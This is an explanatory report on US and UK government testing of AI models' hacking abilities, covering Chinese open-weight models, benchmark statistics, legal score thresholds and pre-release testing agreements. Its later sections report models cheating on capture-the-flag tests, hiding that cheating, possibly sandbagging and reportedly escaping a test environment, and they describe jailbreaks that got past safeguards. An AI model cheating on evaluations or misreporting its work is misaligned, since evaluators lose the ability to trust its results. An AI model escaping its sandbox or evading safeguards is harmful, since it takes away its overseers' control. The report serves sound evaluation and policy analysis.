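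The more companies deploy a model that strangers can hijack, the more victims there are. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Adoption matters less when the danger is attackers using the model themselves, because they need only one copy. Kimi K2 Thinking's first-month downloads were a tenth of R1's, but that figure doesn't show who has the model.

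How much a model adds to the risk of attack depends on what attackers could already get. In autumn 2025 they could download gpt-oss, a free American model that scored higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on both hacking benchmarks. Judging by those scores, DeepSeek's models probably gave attackers little that they lacked. Kimi K2 Thinking is more likely to have added something, since it beat gpt-oss by eight points on CVE-Bench, though gpt-oss scored higher on Cybench.

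Even so, open weights change the problem in a way that scores don't measure. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts, quickly tighten its filters or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once people have copies of the weights. Baptista and Chen describe Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 as including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and researchers have techniques for weakening it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while the model continued to do most of its normal tasks.

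Releasing open weights is therefore a permanent decision, made with the information available on the day. If testers discover a year later that a better scaffold doubles the model's success rate, the developer cannot respond as the developer of a closed model could. If open models lag by eight months, defenders have roughly that long after a new hacking skill appears in a closed American model before anyone can use that skill without supervision.

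Z.ai makes a serious case for the other side, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced cyber defense tools rather than depend on a few companies that decide who gets access. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

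Which side is right depends largely on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws a model finds. A software company with good engineers may gain more from a free model than its attackers do, but a hospital running ten-year-old equipment gains little from learning about flaws it cannot fix. Both will face attackers with the same model, so an average over all defenders hides the losses of the slowest ones.

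### The models that came afterward

The DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking reports described models well behind the best American ones at hacking. Later Chinese models were much better.

The center published tests of three of them. Its report on GLM-5.2 came out in July 2026, and its joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed within days. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (The center's own report had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so scores on even a standard test can shift by a few points between runs.) But Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models did so on 20 on average. The two institutes published these results on July 23, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27. A warning could still have affected the release, though neither institute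 had the power to delay it.

On September 17 the center published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the center found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.

Anthropic's researchers found an even smaller gap on one measure. In their ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 56. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when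 open ones look dangerous, but the security firm Irregular found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and never refused an offensive task.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, Moonshot instead removed hacking material from the training data and from the exercises used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, and still beat its predecessor. This protection is more promising than refusals for an open-weight model, because users cannot unlock a skill the model never learned. But they could try to train the model to hack, and the 9.5-point drop leaves most of its hacking ability in place.

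People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) confirms that Moonshot has since released the full weights. Moonshot calls the model the largest open-source one in the world. By early December 2026, the US government had published no test of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The center had stopped publishing its findings on models, so it had not said publicly whether Moonshot's filtering works or how much of the lost skill a user could restore.

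### Whether the reports serve trade rivalry

The charge that the center's reports serve American commerce more than security rests mostly on the first report. Lutnick used its findings to promise "continued U.S. leadership in AI". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the label "adversary AI" for Chinese models. Besides hijacking and jailbreaks, the center reported on prices, market share and how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The report came out while Washington was becoming more hostile to Chinese technology, and by the summer of 2026 officials there were debating whether to ban Chinese models or only restrict them.

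The comparison of costs is the weakest part of the report. The center found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Cybernews pointed out that this compared the huge V3.1 with the relatively small GPT-5-mini. The center paired them because they performed similarly, which is a sensible way to compare prices. But NIST used this one pairing to support a broad claim, made in a heading, that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models".

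The center's defenders can point out that its instructions covered the adoption of foreign models and the state of international competition, so a report on these subjects does not prove that anyone distorted the science. They can also point to findings that did not help American companies. In May 2026, the center reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. That report contains no statement from Lutnick. The model's weights are public, so DeepSeek or anyone else can repeat the tests.

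Estimates from other organizations provide a better check on bias, because if the center were shading its results to flatter American companies, it should report longer lags than they do. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). UK AISI had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

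| Model | Tester | Skills compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The center | Five domains | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The center | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | The center | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

On hacking, the center's figures are at or below the low end of the others. The center appears to have reported them honestly, though their political use is a separate matter. A four-month lag also makes it harder to claim that American AI dominates, and it is a much stronger reason to worry about attacks than anything Lutnick cited in 2025.

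The remaining part of the charge concerns selection. The center chose which Chinese models to write about and published their failures in detail, while it mostly gave American developers their test results in confidence. The three reports compare Chinese models with GPT-5 or Opus 4.6, but give much less information about what those American models could do for an attacker who got past their filters.

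## What a cyber test score can show

The center's published reports use scores mainly to compare models. A law that attached a duty to a score would require deciding whether a single model is above a fixed threshold, which is harder. The center has drafted two sets of relevant voluntary guidance. NIST AI 800-2 covers how to run a benchmark and report the result, and NIST AI 800-1 covers how developers should manage the risk that people will misuse their models.

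### The center's guidance on benchmarks

The center published the first draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The draft covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a computer can run and score without a human judge. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the center wrote that the draft reflects its experience of testing frontier models with American companies. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, but the center also hoped to help people who rely on test results when buying such systems. In July the guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of testing bodies, still referred readers to the January draft. In August NIST published a separate draft, which does not replace AI 800-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method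 for designing assessments of any kind of AI system.

In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, Smith (2026) reports that the center recommends evaluators begin by writing down which ability they want to measure and how they will use the result. Finding out whether a model could help a criminal gang break into hospitals requires a different test from finding out which model would be better for a security team, even though both concern hacking.

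Evaluators then choose benchmarks and state whether each one measures the ability directly or indirectly. Building an exploit for a real browser flaw is close to a direct measure of exploit development, while a capture-the-flag puzzle is an indirect one. The center considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. Much of hacking doesn't fit that description, since the success of a phishing email depends on the person who reads it and a defended network changes as its defenders respond.

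Evaluators then set the test protocol, which covers the tools, the computing budget and internet access. Models score higher when they are allowed to reason for longer, so the computing budget affects results. The center highlights internet access as a particularly important choice because a model may look up the answers. Evaluators should report the uncertainty in each score and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

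Comparing models fairly means testing them all with the same tools and budget, but estimating how dangerous a model is means testing it with the tools and budget that suit it best, since an attacker would use those. A tester who wants both a fair comparison and an estimate of danger has to run the test twice or decide which matters more.

None of this shows what an official should do with a test score. NAAIMES's guide does not cover how to interpret results. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on the center's research blog, lists as an open question how well tests before release predict a model's risks and effects afterward.

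### A worked example

The following example is invented, although OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet happened to get the same totals in late 2024. A benchmark has 40 hacking tasks. Model A solves 18 (45%) and model B solves 14 (35%). The standard errors, as shares of 1, are:

- Model A: √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.079
- Model B: √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.075
- The gap between them: √(0.079² + 0.075²) ≈ 0.109

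The gap is 10 points and its standard error is about 11, so the test is only weak evidence that A is the better hacker. Two equally able models would differ by four or more tasks about 40% of the time.

Suppose that a rule applies to any model that can solve at least 40% of such tasks. A's 95% confidence interval is 45% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 30 to 60%, and the threshold falls well inside that range. A model with a true success rate of 39%, slightly below the threshold, would still solve 18 or more tasks over a quarter of the time. Neither an official nor A's developer could say with confidence whether A had crossed the threshold.

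Because both models attempted the same tasks, comparing them only on the tasks that one solved and the other failed is more precise. The evidence for A is strongest if it solved all 14 of the tasks that B solved and four more. If the models were equally able, each of those four tasks would be like a coin toss, and the same model would win all four one time in eight. This would suggest that A is more able, but it would be weak support for a legal penalty.

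The 45% could describe accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions or accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Executive Gov reports that NIST distinguished these two measures in AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication. Running A repeatedly on the same 40 tasks would estimate the first precisely but would do little for the second, which is the one that matters for a rule about hacking ability. NIST recommends statistical models that often estimate the uncertainty more precisely and are closely related to the formula the center uses to rank models. CAISI illustrated these statistical models with results from 22 AI models on three general benchmarks, none of them about hacking.

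A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a 92% chance in 50. The same model could therefore score far below or far above a 40% threshold, depending on the scoring rule. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy without reliability is not enough. In hacking, how much reliability matters depends on whether the attacker can tolerate failed attempts.

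### Scores that are too low

A model looks safer than it is when testers fail to elicit its full abilities. In the January 2025 draft of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised evaluators to estimate how much users might improve a model after release and add this to their assessment, allowing more for models unlike their predecessors. A few testers working for a few weeks can miss improvements that users find later, since everyone with access to the model can keep experimenting for as long as they like.

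The center's tests of GLM-5.2 showed that even one missing prompt can lower a score noticeably. In the hypothetical example, a drop of five points would move model A from 45% to 40%. A new scaffold could have a much larger effect, and nobody can quantify that uncertainty in advance.

A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognized a test. Capture-the-flag puzzles are easy to recognize because the model has to find a flag. CAISI found that all 14 models in one set of its logs had tried at least once to guess the flag from clues in the prompt instead of solving the puzzle, though none succeeded. This is evidence that models respond to the format of a test, but not that any model hid its ability. Deliberate failure is hard to detect because it can look the same as inability in a log. Fine-tuning, or further training on similar tasks, is a partial check that the institute lists among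 its elicitation methods. If a little training raises the score a lot, the model probably had the ability already.

### Scores that are too high

Leaked answers inflate scores. Many hacking benchmarks reuse old competition puzzles, and contestants post their solutions online. The solutions can get into a model's training data, or the model can find them during the test. CAISI searched its own logs and found that GPT-5 and the earlier o3 had fetched Cybench solutions from the web. In another case, the testers had left a solution in a configuration file that models could read.

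The usual remedy is to keep the tasks secret. NIST (2026) launched a program in July that tests volunteered models on data their developers have never seen, although PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will start with models that interpret images. The center has also begun building private tests with partners. The first, released in October with Scale AI, has 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, on the need for data that models have never seen. Secrecy makes regulation harder, however, because a company facing a penalty would want to inspect the tasks it had failed, and each inspection makes the test less secret.

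Shortcuts are a separate problem, because they let a model earn points without using the skill being tested. On CVE-Bench, a program judges an exploit by its effect, such as whether the target server has stopped responding. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the program awarded the point. CAISI found successes of this kind in 4.8% of its CVE-Bench logs, and found that models had looked up answers online in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Both figures are minimums, since the AI tool that searched the logs may have missed cases.

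These shortcuts affect some models more than others, which an average doesn't show. Opus 4 was among the models that used them, and it led GPT-5 on CVE-Bench by about one point in CAISI's 2025 comparison. CAISI's version of the benchmark had only 15 tasks, so a score near 67% can have a standard error of up to 12 points even without any cheating.

Knocking a server offline by flooding it with data may still count as an attack, even if the testers had another method in mind. But it takes little skill, and attackers could do it long before language models existed, so a point earned this way is weak evidence of what the model adds. A shortcut that required breaking out of the test environment would spoil the score, but it would also be evidence of a dangerous skill, perhaps better evidence than the task itself.

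Cheating is probably a growing problem. CyberScoop reports that in July 2026 UK AISI tested models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for cheating on capture-the-flag tasks, and that every one tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report it when asked, and their written reasoning often contained no sign of it. The Decoder describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol considered whether one action would break the rules and then took a different forbidden action. UK AISI warned that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect. Testers therefore need to read the logs of what models did, and CAISI cautions that spot checks may miss rare behavior. It encourages evaluators to say how they reviewed their logs when they report a score.

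### Benchmarks that wear out

The institute advised evaluators to choose benchmarks with "headroom", or room for scores to rise, and with tasks of varied difficulty. Hacking benchmarks lose headroom fast. The best score on Cybench rose from 45% in the center's December 2024 tests to 73.5% by September 2025. GPT-5.5 then solved 71% of the tasks in the larger set that replaced Cybench, in the first results the center published from that set.

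A legal threshold based on a benchmark score becomes a problem well before any model reaches 100%. In December 2024, a threshold of 40% on Cybench would have covered only o1. By the following autumn gpt-oss, which anyone could download, scored 49.5%. Even allowing for differences in how the center ran the two tests, the threshold would soon have covered models already beyond anyone's control. Lawmakers would have had to raise it, accepting a level of ability that had worried them a year earlier, or keep it and cover nearly every new model. Evaluators can keep a benchmark useful for longer by giving models less information about the flaw they must exploit, but the new scores are then not comparable with the old ones.

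### Puzzles and defended networks

A low score on easy tasks is better evidence that a model cannot carry out real attacks than a high score is that it can. The institute reasoned that a model that cannot solve puzzles human experts finish quickly is unlikely to exploit real flaws that take experts much longer. This argument had some force in 2024, when no model could solve the Cybench puzzles that had taken human teams longest. Once a model solves the hard puzzles, that reassurance is gone, but the model may still be unable to break into a well-defended company.

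A high score for finding memory errors is weak evidence of skill at finding design flaws in login systems, and the reverse is also true. Tests of social engineering, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, are less developed than tests of code. Real networks have intrusion detection systems, email filters and staff who respond to alarms, while the simulated network on which the center and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 had no live defenders.

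Test scores can also understate what a model can do against real targets. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face. A single incident can't establish a success rate, but it is a reason not to assume that a model tested only on simulated targets will always fail against real ones. The best evidence would come from authorized attacks on real, defended systems, compared with the same attacks attempted by people without the model. Such exercises are slow and expensive, and each one yields a single data point.

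### Arguments over a numeric threshold

The center at first favored a kind of threshold. In its first draft of AI 800-1, in July 2024, NIST told developers to define a threshold for each "threat profile", which describes an attacker, the harmful task and the abilities that would help. Developers were to adjust or halt work on a model until the risk of its theft was within their limits. In the second draft, NIST replaced this with advice to match safeguards to a model's expected abilities, given each company's tolerance for risk. It also suggested a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk estimated before release and the actual risk afterward, because attackers may keep learning how to misuse a model. If safeguards were not enough, NIST advised developers to consider changing or delaying the release.

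Even in the first draft, companies would have set the thresholds themselves, and the thresholds concerned risk rather than test scores. To turn a score into a risk, a company has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, and each estimate adds uncertainty.

Commenters disagreed about the role of risk thresholds. GovAI, a research organization, argued in response to the first draft that comparing risk estimates with a set level should not determine whether a company releases a model. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took the opposite view in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) and asked for risk thresholds in the final version.

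Of the dangers the center studies, hacking is probably the best suited to a numeric threshold. Testers can have a model attack real software on an isolated machine without hurting anyone, which is impossible with a real pathogen. A threshold fixed in advance also prevents a company with a launch date from deciding after a bad result that the test was unimportant, or an official from inventing a stricter standard for a company out of favor.

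Harm depends heavily on things that no test of the model measures, such as how quickly hospitals install patches. If developers know the threshold score, they can also aim just below it. A company could train a model to do worse on puzzles like those in the test while leaving its ability to exploit real software mostly intact. The risk implied by a score also depends on whether the model is closed and well monitored or available for anyone to download.

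These objections count against blocking a release because of a score alone. They are much weaker against using the score to decide which models to examine more closely, because a false alarm then takes some testing time and the closer examination can correct it. The institute similarly advises starting with cheap tests and paying for realistic ones if the cheap tests are inconclusive or show a possible danger.

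### What a law would need from a score

Anyone who writes a threshold into law must first decide who bears the uncertainty. In the invented example, model A's interval was about 30 to 60% and model B's is about 20 to 50%. Three reasonable readings of "above 40%" give three different outcomes:

| Rule | Model A (45%) | Model B (35%) |
|---|---|---|
| The score is above 40% | Covered | Not covered |
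| The whole interval is above 40% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Any part of the interval is above 40% | Covered | Covered |

The second rule makes the government prove that a model is dangerous, and the third makes the developer prove that it isn't. The choice between them can't be made on statistical grounds, but using more tasks can reduce how often they disagree. With 400 tasks and the same percentages, A's interval would be about 40.1 to 49.9% and B's about 30.3 to 39.7%, and all three rules would give the same result for each model. The center's set of 285 puzzles would be slightly too small for this. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, and since puzzles from one source tend to resemble each other, a real test would need more. The rules will still disagree about a model whose true rate is very close to the line, however many tasks there are.

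The law would also have to specify the test conditions, including the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts and the allowance for later improvement. If officials expected users to raise a model's score by ten points after release, they would have to set the trigger at 30% to catch models that could reach 40%, and the law would then cover model B on its raw score.

Keeping the tasks secret protects the test but makes it hard for a developer to contest its score. The classified benchmark ordered in June 2026 takes this secrecy furthest. An independent laboratory with the necessary clearance could repeat the test and check the logs for leaks and shortcuts without showing the developer the tasks.

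The hardest requirement to meet is evidence that models above the line help real attackers more than models below it do. Testers could gather some of this evidence by comparing scores with what attackers achieve using models already on the market, as the institute recommended. Without it, a court or legislature could not give a developer a good reason for setting the line at 40% instead of 60%. Because benchmarks stop being useful quickly, someone would also have to repeat the comparison often, perhaps every year, and have the authority to move the line.

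## Testing American models before release, August 2025 to May 2026

Unreleased American models, unlike DeepSeek's open-weight models, stay on their developers' servers, so CAISI gets access only if the developers agree. CAISI wrote in December 2025 that leading companies take part "on a voluntary basis" to get help evaluating their most capable models before release.

### How a test under the agreements works

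The developer decides which versions of a model to hand over. For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched in April 2026, the center received two checkpoints, or saved versions. The first was representative of the version OpenAI planned to launch, and the second refused fewer requests about hacking. The center's experts used the first and switched to the second when they met a refusal. OpenAI describes this procedure in the model's system card, a document it published about the model's abilities, tests and risks. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

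Testing the safeguards themselves takes more access. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave both institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against each added layer. Anthropic also shared internal documents on how the safeguards work, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that scan conversations for misuse. The scores showed testers how close an attempt had come to working, while an ordinary attacker learns only whether it worked.

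The center runs automated tests like those it uses on Chinese models, and its experts also test each model by hand. It gets access to private benchmarks through research agreements. NIST's March 2026 presentation lists such agreements with organizations including Carnegie Mellon University, the think tank RAND and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Other agencies join the testing through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which the center chairs. Its founding members in November 2024 included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members help develop tests, take part in evaluations and comment on the results. The agreements also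 allow testing in classified environments, where government experts could presumably use attack methods too sensitive to show a company.

The company then uses the findings to improve its safeguards and its own testing. The task force also aims to pass findings to national security agencies for use in their own work. The company decides whether to change its product, and NIST describes any resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements". The company also largely controls what the public learns.

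### Flaws that testers found in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work on September 12, 2025. The clearest case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses the web for a user. The center's team had early access to it and attacked the released version in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

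The center's testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the mistaken first judgment to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account attributes it to the center.

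Anthropic reported that the two institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to catch jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They got past early versions with hidden instructions and disguised requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually, but one jailbreak worked so broadly that the company restructured its safeguards. Anthropic credited "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what, so the center's share is unclear.

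Later that month, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presented these repairs as results of the center's research with UK AISI. The repairs are good evidence that voluntary testing can make products safer, but weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that threatened its sales. OpenAI had strong reason to fix a flaw that exposed its own customers, and the repair took a day. Neither account describes a finding that a model was too good at hacking to release, which would require a company to give up sales.

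### Why hacking became urgent in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public. Staff had been using an early version since February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave a small number of partners access through Project Glasswing to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that about 40 organizations had access.

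No law required this decision. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company made a judgment about a specific model and could have decided otherwise.

The test results explain its concern. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. In December 2024, the center had scored o1 at 45% on the full set of 40. Because Cybench had become too easy, Anthropic relied more on tests with real software. In one of these, CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and must reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. With that many tasks, the standard error of each score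 is only about one percentage point, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Anthropic also tested whether models could turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. It gave each model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, with five attempts per group. Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs to run code of its choosing, while Opus 4.6 did so with only one, and unreliably. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has since fixed. The test environment left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so a success was not a complete attack on a user.

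UK AISI independently tested Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model's results were still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt, the most AISI tried, so an attacker with more money might do better.

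The increase in ability was larger than expected. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. It later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it could not tell whether a new trend had begun. In June, however, Anthropic rated Mythos 5, which soon became the subject of an export-control order, only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests such as exploit development.

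### Two developers and two decisions

Withholding one model gave defenders little time, because within weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on UK AISI's tests. The main published results for the two models and Opus 4.6 are below. A dash means the tester's published results, as described here, include no figure for that model.

| Test | Tester | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
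|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 capture-the-flag puzzles (%) | The center | 46 | 66 | 71 |
| ExploitBench (%) | The center | – | 57 | 41 |
| CyberGym (%) | Anthropic | 67 | 83 | – |
| "The Last Ones", completed attempts out of ten | UK AISI | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Ten attempts are too few to show whether the last two models differ in success rate, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of roughly 11 to 60%, and one in ten with roughly 2 to 40%.

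OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" but not "Critical" in hacking ability under its own Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A "Critical" model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks at least once in 16 tries, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. In days-long research on real, widely used software, it found credible memory flaws but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI therefore released the model with filters and reserved some advanced security uses for vetted customers.

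The Decoder reports that UK AISI researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that bypassed those filters on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged for testing. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. No rule required OpenAI to wait for that check before launch.

Two companies with models of similar hacking ability made opposite decisions about public access, each for plausible reasons. Defenders lose a useful tool when a company withholds a strong model, and OpenAI argued that its filters would slow attackers while its program for vetted customers helped defenders. But the public's level of risk depended on which company had built the model. The government had tested at least one of the two models before launch but had no authority to decide which approach should apply.

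### What the system cards credit to the center

Companies' system cards are the main public record of the center's tests of American models in this period, but they contain few details. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 lists the center in its contents, under testing for biological risks. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic thanked unnamed "government organizations" that had tested the model in areas including hacking. The outside test results in that card closely match those that UK AISI published, including the model's failure on an industrial control simulation. Anthropic did not say whether the center had tested the model before the April announcement.

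The GPT-5.5 card allows a direct comparison because OpenAI gave both institutes the same two kinds of checkpoint for their hacking tests. The center found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of puzzles and a flaw-finding benchmark. In manual tests, its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. The card does not include any scores from the center.

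The published UK AISI results include scores and margins of error. Given five attempts at each expert-level task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them, plus or minus 12.9 points, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, plus or minus 19.8. Those figures are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, with GPT-5.5 solving 19 and GPT-5.4 solving 15. The gap would then be four tasks, and the margins overlap. The center's word "marginal" can't be checked in the same way, but it is a useful correction to the scores because experts who work with a model may notice that higher scores on puzzles bring little practical help.

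The center published its measurements of the strongest American models in its reports on Chinese ones. Its May 1 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro included a GPT-5.5 score for comparison, and its July report on GLM-5.2 included figures for Mythos Preview.

Companies credited the center with even less in later cards. Transformer found in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the center. The difference may partly reflect resources, since UK AISI has more than three times the center's staff. The center may also have found vulnerabilities that the cards omit, because companies choose what to publish.

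UK AISI's access to models also depends on the companies. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic said that model and Fable 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any it had released. A company can therefore withdraw from voluntary testing even when its model is more capable than those it submitted before.

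### A director for four days

The center changed directors in the same month that Mythos Preview drew attention to its work. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, but he was out of the job after four days.

Accounts of the reason differ. MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology, cites a *Washington Post* report that Burns, the new director, had to resign after the White House realized that Anthropic was a former employer. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". A Commerce Department official told Mitchell that Burns was still going through the hiring process when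 the department decided to "move in a different direction".

The department chose Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office, and had most recently spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Unlike Burns, who had worked at two of the companies whose models the center tests, Fall had no such ties, which could make the center look more independent of industry. But if the *Post* is right that the White House removed Burns over a former employer with which it was in dispute, the center would look less independent of the White House.

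Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview even as the Pentagon treated the company as a security risk.

### The agreements of May 5, 2026

On May 5, NIST announced that the center had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release and for joint research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, first signed in 2024, were continuing under updated terms. NIST said the center had renegotiated these earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

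NIST also disclosed for the first time how many evaluations the center had completed. There were more than 40, including some of leading models that remained unreleased. Mythos Preview fits that description, but NIST named no models. If all the evaluations took place after the first agreements in August 2024, the center averaged about two a month. NIST did not say how many models they covered, how many concerned hacking, or how often one had led a company to change or delay anything, so the total does not show what the testing achieved.

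Axios called the announcement a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. It came a day after reports that the administration was considering executive action on cybersecurity and a requirement for government clearance of new models. The agreements were a smaller change. Eleven months earlier, Lutnick had told the center to make voluntary agreements with developers. NIST wrote only that the new ones "enable" the government to test models before release. It did not say that a company must submit every model, wait for the results or act on them, and did not disclose the detailed terms.

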